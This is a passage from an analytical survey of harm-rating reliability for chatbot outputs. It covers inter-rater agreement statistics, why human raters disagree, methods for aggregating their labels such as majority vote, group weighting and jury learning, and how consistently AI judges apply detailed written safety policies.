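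Even so, all three clinicians gave the same rating only about 75% of the time. When two of them differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. They disagreed most often, 34% of the time, about whether the chatbot guided users towards human help. This part of the form is also the closest to Joan's case, because a chatbot fails it by discouraging or trying to replace human support.

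A detailed form probably explains some of the gap between the two studies, but they differ in other ways. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians all worked for the same company and rated whole conversations, whereas the psychiatrists rated single replies.

### Which harms people rate consistently

Comparisons within a study best show which harms raters agree about, because the raters and the method are usually the same. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports how much raters agreed on several kinds of content in tweets from different countries. Kappa was 0.50 when they sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral.

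| Study | More agreement | Less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Physical harm, stereotyping | Pity, erasure |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Adult content (0.71), whether hate is violent (0.67) | Scams (0.25) |
| Jafari and colleagues | Replies that might punish behaviour related to ADHD | Replies that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations |

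Raters tend to agree when the harmful feature is visible in the text, such as nudity, a threat of violence or an instruction to touch a hot pan. They agree less when they have to infer the harm, such as whether a tweet's author is trying to cheat people, or whether a sympathetic remark would strike a disabled reader as pity. The Friday reply belongs in the second group because a rater can see that it encourages Joan to stay in, but not whether she needed a quiet night or was starting to withdraw from her friends.

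Raters do not always agree more when the harm is more serious. The three psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about replies on suicide than about replies on ADHD. Presumably all three think suicide is a terrible outcome, but they can still disagree about which replies make it more likely.

### Four kinds of repeatability

Most published figures measure whether raters in the same group agree with one another. An evaluator may also want to know whether a rater would give the same label twice, whether another group would reach the same result, and whether the labels would hold in another language or culture.

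A rater who changes her own labels from one month to the next cannot agree reliably with anyone else. Radiologists have long studied this inconsistency in reading scans. But *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports no known earlier work on hate speech that checked whether raters were consistent with themselves. Without such a check, evaluators cannot tell how much of the disagreement between two raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency. AI judges do well on this measure, and those Bentley and colleagues tested gave nearly the same ratings on five runs.

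Two groups of raters can give similar average ratings even when the people within each group disagree. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) compared two groups who rated tweets about the European refugee crisis, only one of which saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Agreement between individuals was very low, with alphas from 0.18 to 0.29, and the definition did not consistently improve it. But the share of people who called a given tweet hate speech was similar in the two groups, with a correlation of 0.90.

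That result may not hold for groups that differ more. Ferrao and colleagues compared their students' labels with the existing labels for the same prompts and found that 27.5% had changed from safe to harmful or the reverse. They describe the earlier labels as the work of automated labellers, so the comparison is between people and software, not two groups of people. Even so, a developer's choice of labels would change how more than a quarter of these borderline prompts were classified.

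Studies in several languages often measure agreement only within each language. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the kappa for whether hate was violent ranged from 0.45 to 0.79 across languages. These figures do not show whether speakers of different languages would label the same post alike, because raters in two countries could each agree perfectly among themselves and give opposite labels. Kim and colleagues note that "handicapped" is a government term in French but offensive in English. If an evaluator translated an English test into French and kept the labels, some would be wrong however well the original raters had agreed.

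### Agreement is not correctness

Raters who agree can all be wrong, particularly if they all lack the same knowledge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody on their team had direct experience of being Deaf or hard of hearing. All four raters might therefore miss something in a reply that a Deaf user would notice immediately, and this shared mistake would not lower kappa.

Training can also increase agreement without making the labels more accurate. In the study of posts from Myanmar, average agreement between pairs of raters rose from 69% to 93% over four rounds of labelling and peer feedback. The raters may have learned to apply the definition properly or picked up one another's mistakes, since either would increase agreement.

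Agreement is also weak evidence for a sceptic who rejects the values the raters share. Three people who dislike companion chatbots might all label the Friday reply harmful, but this would not persuade the company. The same label would be stronger evidence if it also came from people who think such chatbots are good for lonely users. The conclusion would then not depend on taking one side, as with Alexandrova's test of whether a finding survives disagreement about values.

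Raters can disagree even when there is a fact to find. Whether a tweet is part of a scam is a matter of fact, because it depends on what its author is trying to do, yet raters agreed less about scams than about hate speech. Scams may have been rare in the sample, which would lower kappa, but raters also cannot see an author's plans. Similarly, the psychiatrists could not tell from reading a reply what a suicidal person would do after receiving it. If researchers could follow such users safely, they might find that one of the three had been right about which replies were dangerous.

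## Why raters disagree and how to combine their ratings

Suppose three people rate the Friday reply and only one calls it harmful. She may have misread the task and judged Joan's message instead of the chatbot's reply. She may have applied a ban on "discouraging contact with friends" more broadly than the other two. Or she may read the policy as they do, but think an evening with friends matters more than an evening of comfort. Statistics such as kappa are calculated only from the labels, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

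### Three causes of disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues divide disagreement between raters in the same way, and they argue that each cause needs its own remedy.

| Cause | In Joan's case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about the task | A rater labels Joan's message, not the reply | Better training and quality control |
| Unclear rules | The policy leaves open whether agreeing with a tired user counts as discouraging contact | A clearer policy |
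| Value disagreement | Raters share the facts and understand the rules alike, but differ over how much friendship matters | Deliberation about how to take different views into account |

More training is the wrong remedy when raters disagree over values, because they may learn to report the trainer's values instead of their own. Convening a panel to discuss a concept such as friendship wastes time if raters disagree only because some of them misread an instruction.

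Unclear rules and value disagreement are hard to separate, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a policy that asks for outputs that "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes this vague wording more precise has to decide whose idea of freedom or equality to adopt. In Joan's case, the company could add a sentence saying that a chatbot may support a user's plan to stay in. Raters would then agree more often, but Joan's sister would still object, now to the rule itself. Clearer rules can therefore remove value disagreement from the labels without resolving it.

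Most evaluations also use too few raters to tell the causes of disagreement apart. *DICES Dataset*, by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), reports that evaluations usually have three to five raters per conversation. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate speech dataset with three raters per post, and notes that a two-to-one split could simply mean that one rater misread the post.

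### Inferring a rater's rules from her labels

An evaluator could ask raters to explain their labels, but that takes time, and psychologists have found that people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead try to work out each rater's rules from her labels, and they call the result an Annotator Policy Model.

The researchers start with a list of concepts that might matter to safety, such as weapons or drug use. For one dataset, a language model suggested concepts, and the researchers cut them to 483 by removing duplicates and merging similar ones. Software then marks which concepts appear in each text. The researchers try to keep the concepts factual, so the list includes "mentions a weapon" but not "mentions a weapon in a harmful way". Differences between two raters' models should then reflect how the raters judge the same content.

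Finally, an algorithm looks for a short set of rules that reproduces one rater's labels. It assumes that a text is safe unless something in it counts as evidence of harm. In one version, each rule is a combination of concepts, and the text is unsafe if it satisfies at least one rule. An invented rater of companion chatbots might have this model:

$$\text{unsafe} \iff (\text{user has plans} \land \text{chatbot suggests staying in}) \lor (\text{chatbot belittles friends})$$

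Here $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". If a second rater's model contains only the part about belittling friends, comparing the two models shows that the raters disagree about suggestions to stay in.

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on AI judges. It correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the labels it had not seen from five language models rating replies about drugs and weapons. They also told one AI judge to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference from the labels alone. When they edited texts to remove the features that the method's model of a judge relied on, the judges often changed their labels from unsafe to safe. These are good results for such simple models, but people may follow less regular rules than a language model with a fixed instruction.

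### What raters disagreed about in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues studied human raters using a part of the DICES dataset in which 123 people in the United States each labelled the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and other policy violations. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater's overall verdict as unsafe if she answered "yes" to any question.

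That rule makes the verdicts sensitive to slips. If a rater accidentally answers "yes" to 1% of questions, and her slips are independent, about 15% of the conversations she considers safe will count as unsafe ($1 - 0.99^{16}$). Aroyo and colleagues also excluded 19 of the 123 raters from their own analysis for signs of carelessness, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from error.

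The policy models showed that some raters had clearly misunderstood the task. These raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had answered well. Oesterling and colleagues say the dataset includes all 123 raters, so inattentive raters may account for part of this pattern.

Two other disputes came from gaps in the policy. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, because they thought this implied acceptance. Others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue. The experts who supplied the dataset's official labels considered both kinds of reply safe. A developer could settle either dispute by adding a sentence to the policy, but it would first have to decide whether leaving a bad remark unchallenged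 is itself harmful.

Oesterling and colleagues also built models for demographic groups, using each group's majority labels. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education labelled the reply unsafe, and those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

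The evidence does not establish that these differences are value pluralism, which is how Oesterling and colleagues present them. The two groups may disagree about the tea because they hold different factual beliefs about whether treating a cough at home is risky. The researchers say that their models show what raters disagree about but not why, and that the reason could be differences in values, risk estimates or experience. To identify value disagreement, an evaluator would have to give both groups the same medical information, explain the policy again, and see whether they still disagreed.

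Some of the concepts on the list for DICES are also less factual than the method requires. For example, one rule that distinguished college-educated raters refers to "manipulative" misinformation, and whether something is manipulative is partly a value judgement. The language model that marked the conversations had to make that judgement before the raters were compared.

### How much a rater's background explains

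Another study, *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), suggests that demographic groups are a poor guide to how someone will judge harm. In it, 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). They were told to imagine that an AI assistant would answer each prompt helpfully and accurately. To get prompts that people would dispute, the researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing prompts, from innocent to clearly dangerous, and then selected mostly from the middle of the range.

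Li and colleagues found that features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or danger to children, accounted for 27.3% of the variation in ratings ($R^2$ = 0.273). The raters' own traits, including age, education, politics, moral values and empathy, accounted for only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the statistical model also allowed traits to act in combination. People who used social media more or had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings on average, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones.

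Raters can disagree even when group membership explains little of the variation in their scores. Suppose half the raters score one prompt 80 and another 20, while the other half do the reverse. Both groups average 50, so group membership alone explains none of the variation, although the groups disagree on both prompts. Li and colleagues looked for patterns of this kind and found several small ones. For example, older raters gave less weight to psychological harm.

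Li and colleagues add that traits could never have explained much, because most of the variation comes from differences between prompts. If differences between raters' averages made up 10% of all variation, for example, an $R^2$ of 0.023 would be almost a quarter of what traits could explain on their own. The small $R^2$ still shows that knowing someone's age, politics and education helps little in predicting their rating of a particular prompt. A demographically balanced group of raters may therefore miss some of the main points of view.

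Individuals do seem to have fairly stable standards. When Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 100 of one person's ratings, it predicted that person's other 50 ratings with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. When they gave it everyone's average ratings instead, the error was about 25 points. Part of the improvement from using a person's own ratings may come from how people use the scale, since a model can predict better just by learning that one rater rarely goes above 60. A written summary of the person's values, which GPT-4.1 inferred from the same ratings, gave an error of 23 points, so the summaries left out something that the ratings contained.

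Personalised prediction could help a company give each user a chatbot that follows her own standard of harm, which would be reasonable for swearing or dark jokes. It would not help in Joan's case, because she would probably rate the Friday reply as harmless and the dispute is about whether she would be right.

The ratings might also understate what happened to her. Immediate and tangible dangers such as self-harm raised the ratings, but prompts that involved more psychological or social harm got lower ratings than otherwise similar prompts. An AI model, not the raters, classified the harms in each prompt, so this does not show that people think psychological harm is unimportant. But a developer who weighted harms by these ratings would give less weight to isolation than to crime.

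### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Raters can also disagree because they have different victims in mind. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate AI-generated images from 1,000 prompt-image pairs. For each image, raters scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found it and how harmful others would find it. The table gives the averages for some of the groups.

| Group | Harmful to me | Harmful to others | Difference |
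|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The difference was smaller for women than for men. Wang and colleagues suspected that women were reacting to images of women, so they removed 350 sexual and gender-related images and repeated the comparison. The result was almost the same, which counts against that explanation.

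The scores for others are predictions, which can be roughly checked against the scores raters gave for themselves. Across the five ethnic groups, raters' own scores averaged between 0.70 and 1.09, while their estimates for others averaged between 1.04 and 1.24. Raters may have overestimated how much the images would bother other people, or they may have taken "others" to mean especially vulnerable viewers, such as children or people with traumatic memories, whom several mentioned in their comments.

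Most harm policies do not specify whose reaction a rater should consider. Two raters could agree that the Friday reply would not affect them but might isolate a lonely person, and still label it differently because one answers for herself and the other for users like Joan. The unclear rule causes this disagreement, and the evaluator can easily fix it by asking each rater both how the reply would affect her and how it would affect users like Joan.

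The comments also showed that raters judged things outside the task. Despite instructions to concentrate on the image, some also rated the prompt, much as some DICES raters judged the user. Others found distorted faces disturbing, which the developers would probably have classed as a fault in quality, not safety. 28 raters marked an image of a sleeping man covered in red paint as violent, and some pointed out that people who had not read the prompt would take the paint for blood. Those ratings are hard to call mistakes, since people may well see the image without the prompt.

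### One reply, several verdicts

Some disagreement will probably remain after an evaluator has corrected mistakes and clarified the rules, so she needs a way to combine the ratings. Suppose 100 people rate one reply. In group A, 20 of the 80 raters (25%) call it unsafe, and in group B, 16 of the 20 raters (80%) do. If every rater counts equally, 36% call the reply unsafe. If the two groups count equally, the figure is the average of 25% and 80%, which is 52.5%.

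More generally, if group B has a weight of $w$ and group A has the rest, the combined share is

$$s = 0.25(1-w) + 0.80w$$

This exceeds 50% when $w$ is above about 0.45. The table shows each method's result if a reply counts as unsafe when the share is over 50%.

| Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all raters ($w = 0.2$) | 36% | Safe |
| Equal weight for each group ($w = 0.5$) | 52.5% | Unsafe |
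| Unsafe if most of any group says so | 80% in group B | Unsafe |
| Expert adjudication | The expert's label | Either |
| Jury with 9 seats for A and 3 for B | 39% on average | Safe |
| Jury with 6 seats for each | 52.5% on average | Unsafe |
| Whole distribution | 25% of A, 80% of B | None |

All the methods use the same reply, and all but expert adjudication use the same 100 opinions.

### Majority vote

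Majority vote is simple, and it works well when the question has a correct answer and raters make independent mistakes. If each of three raters is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. It therefore suits questions such as whether a reply names a particular drug.

The argument fails when raters disagree about values, because the majority view is then just the more common view among the people the company happened to recruit. With 80 members of group B and 20 of group A, 69% of raters would call the reply unsafe, and it would be labeled unsafe. In small panels, chance also affects the result. If 36% of a large pool would call the reply unsafe, three raters drawn at random will produce a majority for "unsafe" about 30% of the time.

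*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* suggests that averaging presents a value judgement as fact, and so makes models overconfident about the cases people dispute most. The paper calls this a hypothesis because its evidence covers only the boundary between hateful and offensive posts in one dataset. Oesterling and colleagues found related evidence in the DICES dataset. For most demographic groups, they found rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A model trained on the majority labels would not learn about those objections.

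*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on how researchers collect labels and criticises methods that treat a rater as a faulty instrument. Some of these methods estimate each rater's reliability from how often she agrees with the others, and give dissenters less weight. In the example, such a method could reduce group B's influence below its 20%. Munir and colleagues also argue that poorly paid raters often give the answers they think the client wants, for fear of losing income, so published figures may understate how much people disagree.

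These criticisms are convincing when raters disagree about values, but they are easy to take too far. An evaluator who treated all disagreement as informative would have kept the DICES raters who gave every conversation the same label.

### Equal weight for each group

If each group has equal weight, the verdict does not depend on how many members of each group answered the advertisement. This protects small groups that are frequent targets of abuse, and it makes sense when the harm falls mainly on one of them.

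But the evaluator has to choose the groups, and that choice can change the verdict. If the evaluator splits group A into younger and older members, and 25% of each call the reply unsafe, the average across the three groups is 43% and the verdict changes to safe. This problem is worse if, as *PLURIHARMS* suggests, the usual demographic categories do not match the main divisions of opinion.

Equal weighting also gives each member of group B four times the influence of a member of group A. If two of the 20 people in group B changed their minds, its share would fall to 70% and the combined figure to 47.5%, so the reply would count as safe. An evaluator who plans to use this method should recruit similar numbers from each group.

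### Unsafe if any group says so

A more cautious evaluator could call a reply unsafe whenever most members of any group do. Oesterling and colleagues suggest something similar for their policy models: adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules. They describe this as a way to model more perspectives, not as a replacement for voting. Its advantage is that a smaller group's objections still count when other groups outnumber it.

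The drawback is that each group gets a veto. If most members of one religious group consider advice about contraception harmful, the chatbot would have to withhold it from everybody, including people who need it. Adding a group can increase the number of replies that count as unsafe but never reduce it. The method is therefore better for choosing which replies to review than which to block.

### Expert adjudication

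Experts should settle disputes that depend on specialist knowledge, such as whether a dose of a medicine is dangerous. Experts who wrote a policy can also say what it means. In DICES, the official labels came from company experts who write guidelines for raters, and a pool of five experts checked each label.

These experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the conversations. The experts alone considered 30% unsafe, and the majority alone considered 4% unsafe. A company would therefore report a violation rate 26 percentage points higher with the expert labels than with the majority vote. Aroyo and colleagues do not show who was right. The experts may have noticed dangers that others missed or applied stricter standards.

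Experts can be less strict than other raters. In the study of replies about disability, the expert who settled the disputes flagged fewer subtle harms than raters with relevant personal experience did. An expert labeling the Friday reply would settle what the company's policy implies, but not whether Joan's sister is wrong.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning*, by Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), proposes that a classifier's developer should choose openly whose opinions it follows. First, a model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new text. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. Finally, the software draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's vote, and reports the median jury's decision.

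Gordon and colleagues tested this on social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. Adding information about the rater's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about the individual rater as well reduced it to 0.61. As in *PLURIHARMS*, information about the individual helped much more than information about their groups.

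They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse 16 of the resulting juries. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in these juries as in the original dataset, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. Changing whose opinions count can therefore make a practical difference, even though demographic traits predict individual ratings poorly.

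The method makes the value judgement visible and can use different juries for different subjects, such as one with more women for comments about women. The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In the invented example, a jury with nine members of group A and three of group B would on average call the reply safe, but giving three of group A's seats to group B would reverse that verdict.

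However, the jurors' ratings are only predictions of how real people would rate a comment. Those people never see the comment, so they cannot discuss it or change their minds. The predictions are also likely to be less reliable for people from small groups, because there are few ratings from them to learn from. A developer who can choose the jury could try different ones until it gets the verdict it wants. Gordon and colleagues hope that communities will choose juries together, but the method does not require this.

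### Reporting the whole distribution

An evaluator can also leave the ratings uncombined and report that 25% of group A and 80% of group B called the reply unsafe. Researchers have trained models on this fuller information. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) lists models that learn the distribution of labels, predict each rater's label, or use demographic information.

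Gordon and colleagues object that developers cannot tell from a bare distribution, such as "36% say unsafe", who disagrees or why. Reporting the figures by group helps show who disagrees, and asking raters for their reasons on the most disputed replies would help explain why. Small groups need some protection, since detailed figures about a handful of raters could identify them.

A distribution also does not decide whether the chatbot may send the reply. The company needs one of the other methods for that, and it should choose the method and the weights before it sees the ratings. Otherwise it could use the pooled 36% for this reply and equal weighting for another, choosing whichever made its chatbot look safer. If it publishes the distribution and its rule, as Alexandrova's demand for openness about values would suggest, Joan's sister can check that the company followed the rule and recalculate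 the verdict with weights she thinks are fairer.

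## Written rules and AI judges

When raters disagree because a policy is vague, a more detailed policy can help, but one that settles most borderline cases is too long for a person to keep in mind while labelling. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) therefore give the long version to language models, which can reread all of it for every conversation. Both work for Cisco, which sells products that moderate what chatbots say and so benefits if the method looks good.

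### What a detailed policy contains

Published definitions of harm categories are often only a sentence or two long. One from OpenAI describes harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", without explaining what harassing language is. Berlin and Swanda's policy on harassment is more than 300 lines long. The table shows parts of it next to an invented policy for companion chatbots.

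| Part | Harassment policy | Invented policy on isolating users |
|---|---|---|
| Required elements | A real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. If any is missing, the judge does not flag the conversation | The user mentions a chance to see someone, and the reply gives her a reason not to |
| Exclusions | Criticism, debate, abuse aimed at an AI | The user is ill, or the other person has hurt her |
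| Boundary rulings | Role-play counts if it targets a real person | Agreeing with a user who has already decided to stay in does not count, unless the chatbot offers itself as better company |
| Worked examples | Conversations with the correct labels and the reasons for them | The Friday reply counts, because the chatbot claimed to understand Joan better than her friends do |

Berlin and Swanda call such a document a constitution. They write one by merging a public description of the category, a workbook for human raters and the instructions in their software. These sources contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticising a public figure's work is harassment. Models from different companies then use the draft to label real conversations. Where the models disagree, an AI system looks for the passage that caused the disagreement and proposes an amendment, which a person accepts,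 changes or rejects. Unlike a majority vote, an amendment also settles how to label similar conversations later.

### Intent and content

Each policy produces two labels for a whole conversation. The intent label records whether the user is trying to cause or obtain harm, and the content label records whether harmful material appears.

| Intent | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker, and the chatbot refuses |
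| Yes | Yes | The chatbot writes the message |
| No | Yes | A user asks for a summary of a forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse of a real person |
| No | No | A user asks what counts as harassment at work |

Blocking harmful content and logging harmful intent require separate labels. A company with a public chatbot may only want to block harmful content. An employer may also want to log harmful intent, so that its security team can find people who keep trying even though the chatbot refuses.

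Separate labels for intent and content also suit Joan's case better than the single question about malicious intent that Mishra and colleagues used with their judge. Her conversation could get "no" for intent and "yes" for content if someone had written a policy on isolating users.

### How much the detailed policies helped

Berlin and Swanda first had one model, GPT-5.4, label 392 conversations based on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They used six definitions: four published ones, their own one-paragraph version and the full policy. They then compared the sets of labels with one another and with labels from people. For hate speech, the sets differed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, which ranges from piracy to making drugs, they differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000, so switching definitions changed at least a fifth of the labels even though the model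 and the conversations stayed the same.

Next, they compared three people with three models from different companies, all using the full policy. The table shows, for each group, how many conversations per 1,000 did not get the same intent label from all three.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

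For harassment, the gap amounts to about two of the 392 conversations. The gap for non-violent crime is much larger, but the rule on piracy may account for most of it. The figure of 301 corresponds to about 118 conversations, and Berlin and Swanda mention 100 cases similar to a request to download a copyrighted film for free. Three of the four human raters did not flag that request, although the policy lists piracy as a crime. The raters also had to consider several categories, and sometimes filed a conversation under one and ignored the rest, while the models judged one category at a time. People who judged one category at a time, with a reminder about piracy, might have done much better.

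The largest improvement came on WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. With the one-paragraph definition, the models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the full policy, they disagreed in 0.4, or 57 times fewer. But disagreement between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 about hateful content fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

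These are raw disagreement rates, and harassment is rare in ordinary conversations, so a narrower definition can lower these rates without making the judges more reliable. Suppose two models each flag 30 of 1,000 conversations under a short definition and agree on 20 of them. Under a longer, narrower definition, each flags 3 and they agree on 2. Disagreements fall from 20 to 2, but kappa only rises from 0.66 to 0.67. The full harassment policy has many exclusions and allows a flag only when every element is unambiguously present. Narrowing may therefore explain part of the improvement, but estimating how much would require kappa or the underlying counts.

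The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these cases by hand and found that most were ambiguous. Each model cited a different passage of the same policy, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. For example, one user asked how to build a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, on their own equipment "for learning", and how to make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus 4.6 was the only one of the six models in the study to accept this explanation. How suspicious a judge should be depends partly on whether a false alarm is worse than a missed crime, which is similar to the question Joan's sister and the company disagreed about.

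### Six judges with one-line criteria

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave their AI judges much less guidance. In this study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, six models answered yes-or-no questions, including "Is the response safe?", about replies written by GPT-4o-mini. One set of replies gave advice or made decisions in regulated fields, such as predicting someone's credit score. The other set responded to requests involving violence, self-harm or crime. The researchers translated everything from English into five other languages.

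| Agreement on whether replies were safe | Regulated fields | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, English | 74% | 92% |
| Alpha, English | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Alpha, range over six languages | −0.04 to −0.01 | 0.42 to 0.61 |

For regulated fields, the judges agreed no more than chance would predict, even though raw agreement was 74%. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of these replies unsafe on the ground that an AI should not give such advice, while the others rated most of them safe. In an extreme version of this split, five judges always answer "safe" and the sixth always answers "unsafe". Ten of the 15 pairs of judges then agree on every reply, so raw agreement is 67%, but alpha is about −0.2.

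A better rule could settle this dispute, because the one-line criterion does not specify whether an AI may give financial advice at all. Other inconsistencies look more like reading errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi translation of one reply unsafe because it lacked a warning, but accepted the English original, which also lacked one.

An AI judge can also give consistent verdicts without being able to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. GPT-4o-mini gave the same safety verdict to every reply about regulated fields in all six languages, and it had written those replies itself.

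### How far AI judges agree with people

Three other benchmarks compared AI judges with human raters. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tests models that receive documents along with a question. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage attachment, for example by flattering users or presenting themselves as a replacement for human company. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) simulates counselling sessions in which the client tries to draw harmful replies out of the chatbot.

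| Study | What the AI judge and people labelled | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Whether an answer matched a reference answer | 95–96% | 0.90–0.92 |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Whether and why a model refused | 85% | 0.71–0.73 |
| Huang and colleagues, first check | Whether a reply broke a given rule | 87% | 0.71 |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | The same, with equal numbers of replies for each rule | 82% | 0.65 |
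| Lee and colleagues | Whether a counselling reply was harmful | 78–87% | 0.33–0.39 |

Agreement was highest when the AI judge had a correct answer to compare with, and lowest when it had to recognise harm in counselling. Lee and colleagues describe their result as strong alignment with two counselling experts. The raw percentages are consistent with that description, but the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are too low to support it. The experts considered most of the sampled replies harmful, so a judge that called nearly every reply harmful would also have agreed with them often.

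Lee and colleagues then had a second AI judge label the same chatbot replies. The two judges agreed on between 41% and 62% of them, depending on which chatbot wrote them. Two judges answering yes or no by coin toss would agree on half. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences between the chatbots, but this does not explain why two judges judged the same reply differently.

Both judges had a five-level severity scale written for each type of harm, so detailed criteria are not enough on their own. The judge's ability also matters. Lee and colleagues used two small models, and the smallest model in Berlin and Swanda's study, GPT-5.4 Nano, did worst. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus 4.6, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not, often because Nano reacted to a harmful word and missed the exclusion that followed in the policy.

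Some disagreement between judges comes from differences in scope rather than values. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three safety classifiers, which are models trained to label harmful text. Each flagged between 14% and 20% of replies overall, but on fraud one flagged 0.2% and another 16.2%. They discuss this under the heading "Subjectivity of harm", but the classifier that flagged 0.2% works from four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, so fraud is largely outside its scope.

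A different judge can also change a model's score, even when the rules stay the same. Huang and colleagues had three judges from different companies score the same replies from 26 models. The judges ranked the models in almost the same order (rank correlations of at least 0.96), but the violation rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 28.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 41.2% with GPT-5.4. Huang and colleagues had reworded their rules until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading, and they acknowledge that other judges may read the same words differently.

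### Consistency by stipulation

Even perfect agreement between judges might show only that they follow the same arbitrary rule. An early version of Berlin and Swanda's harassment policy excluded political criticism of public figures. The judge using it missed 26 cases of harassment, including 17 requests to make up defamatory claims about named politicians. All four human raters had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. If several models had applied the exclusion consistently, their agreement would have shown that the rule was clear, but not that spreading lies about a politician is harmless.

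This objection is right about what agreement shows, but it leaves out an advantage of written rules: people can inspect, contest and revise them. Berlin and Swanda could trace the missed cases to particular passages and amend those passages. A later version missed 48% of the harassment cases, down from 65%. They could not have corrected a rater's unspoken intuition so directly. Similarly, Joan's sister could object to the invented policy's ruling that a chatbot may agree with a user who has already decided to stay in, without having to argue about every label that depends on it.

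But she could do this only if she could read the policy. Berlin and Swanda did not release theirs, because the documents describe harmful behaviour in detail and contain examples of attacks. That is a good reason to withhold the examples, but a much weaker one to withhold the required elements and exclusions. Cisco's reviewers also accepted amendments only if they fitted the category's existing scope. The process can therefore make a category clearer, but it gives outsiders no way to challenge what the category covers.

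Huang and colleagues publish their rules and acknowledge that these reflect value choices not everyone shares. They add that people who reject the rules can still use the measurements. For example, someone who sees nothing wrong with a flattering chatbot can still check how often it flatters. Huang and colleagues also state that they do not claim a single violation harms a user.

### Whether judges agree because they are alike

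Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may agree because they share assumptions. Shared assumptions cannot easily explain why Berlin and Swanda's models agreed more when given the longer policy, since their training stayed the same. Oesterling and colleagues' test with drugs and weapons is further evidence that AI judges can follow stipulated rules.

Still, AI judges can share a mistake that no rule corrects. The three judges used by Huang and colleagues agreed closely with one another about flattery, with kappas from 0.68 to 0.82. In a separate sample, pairs of people agreed about flattery 90% of the time, but the judges agreed with those people only 65 to 70% of the time. These percentages are rough because the sample had just 20 replies about flattery, but they are consistent with the suspicion that the models share an idea of excessive praise that differs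 from most people's.

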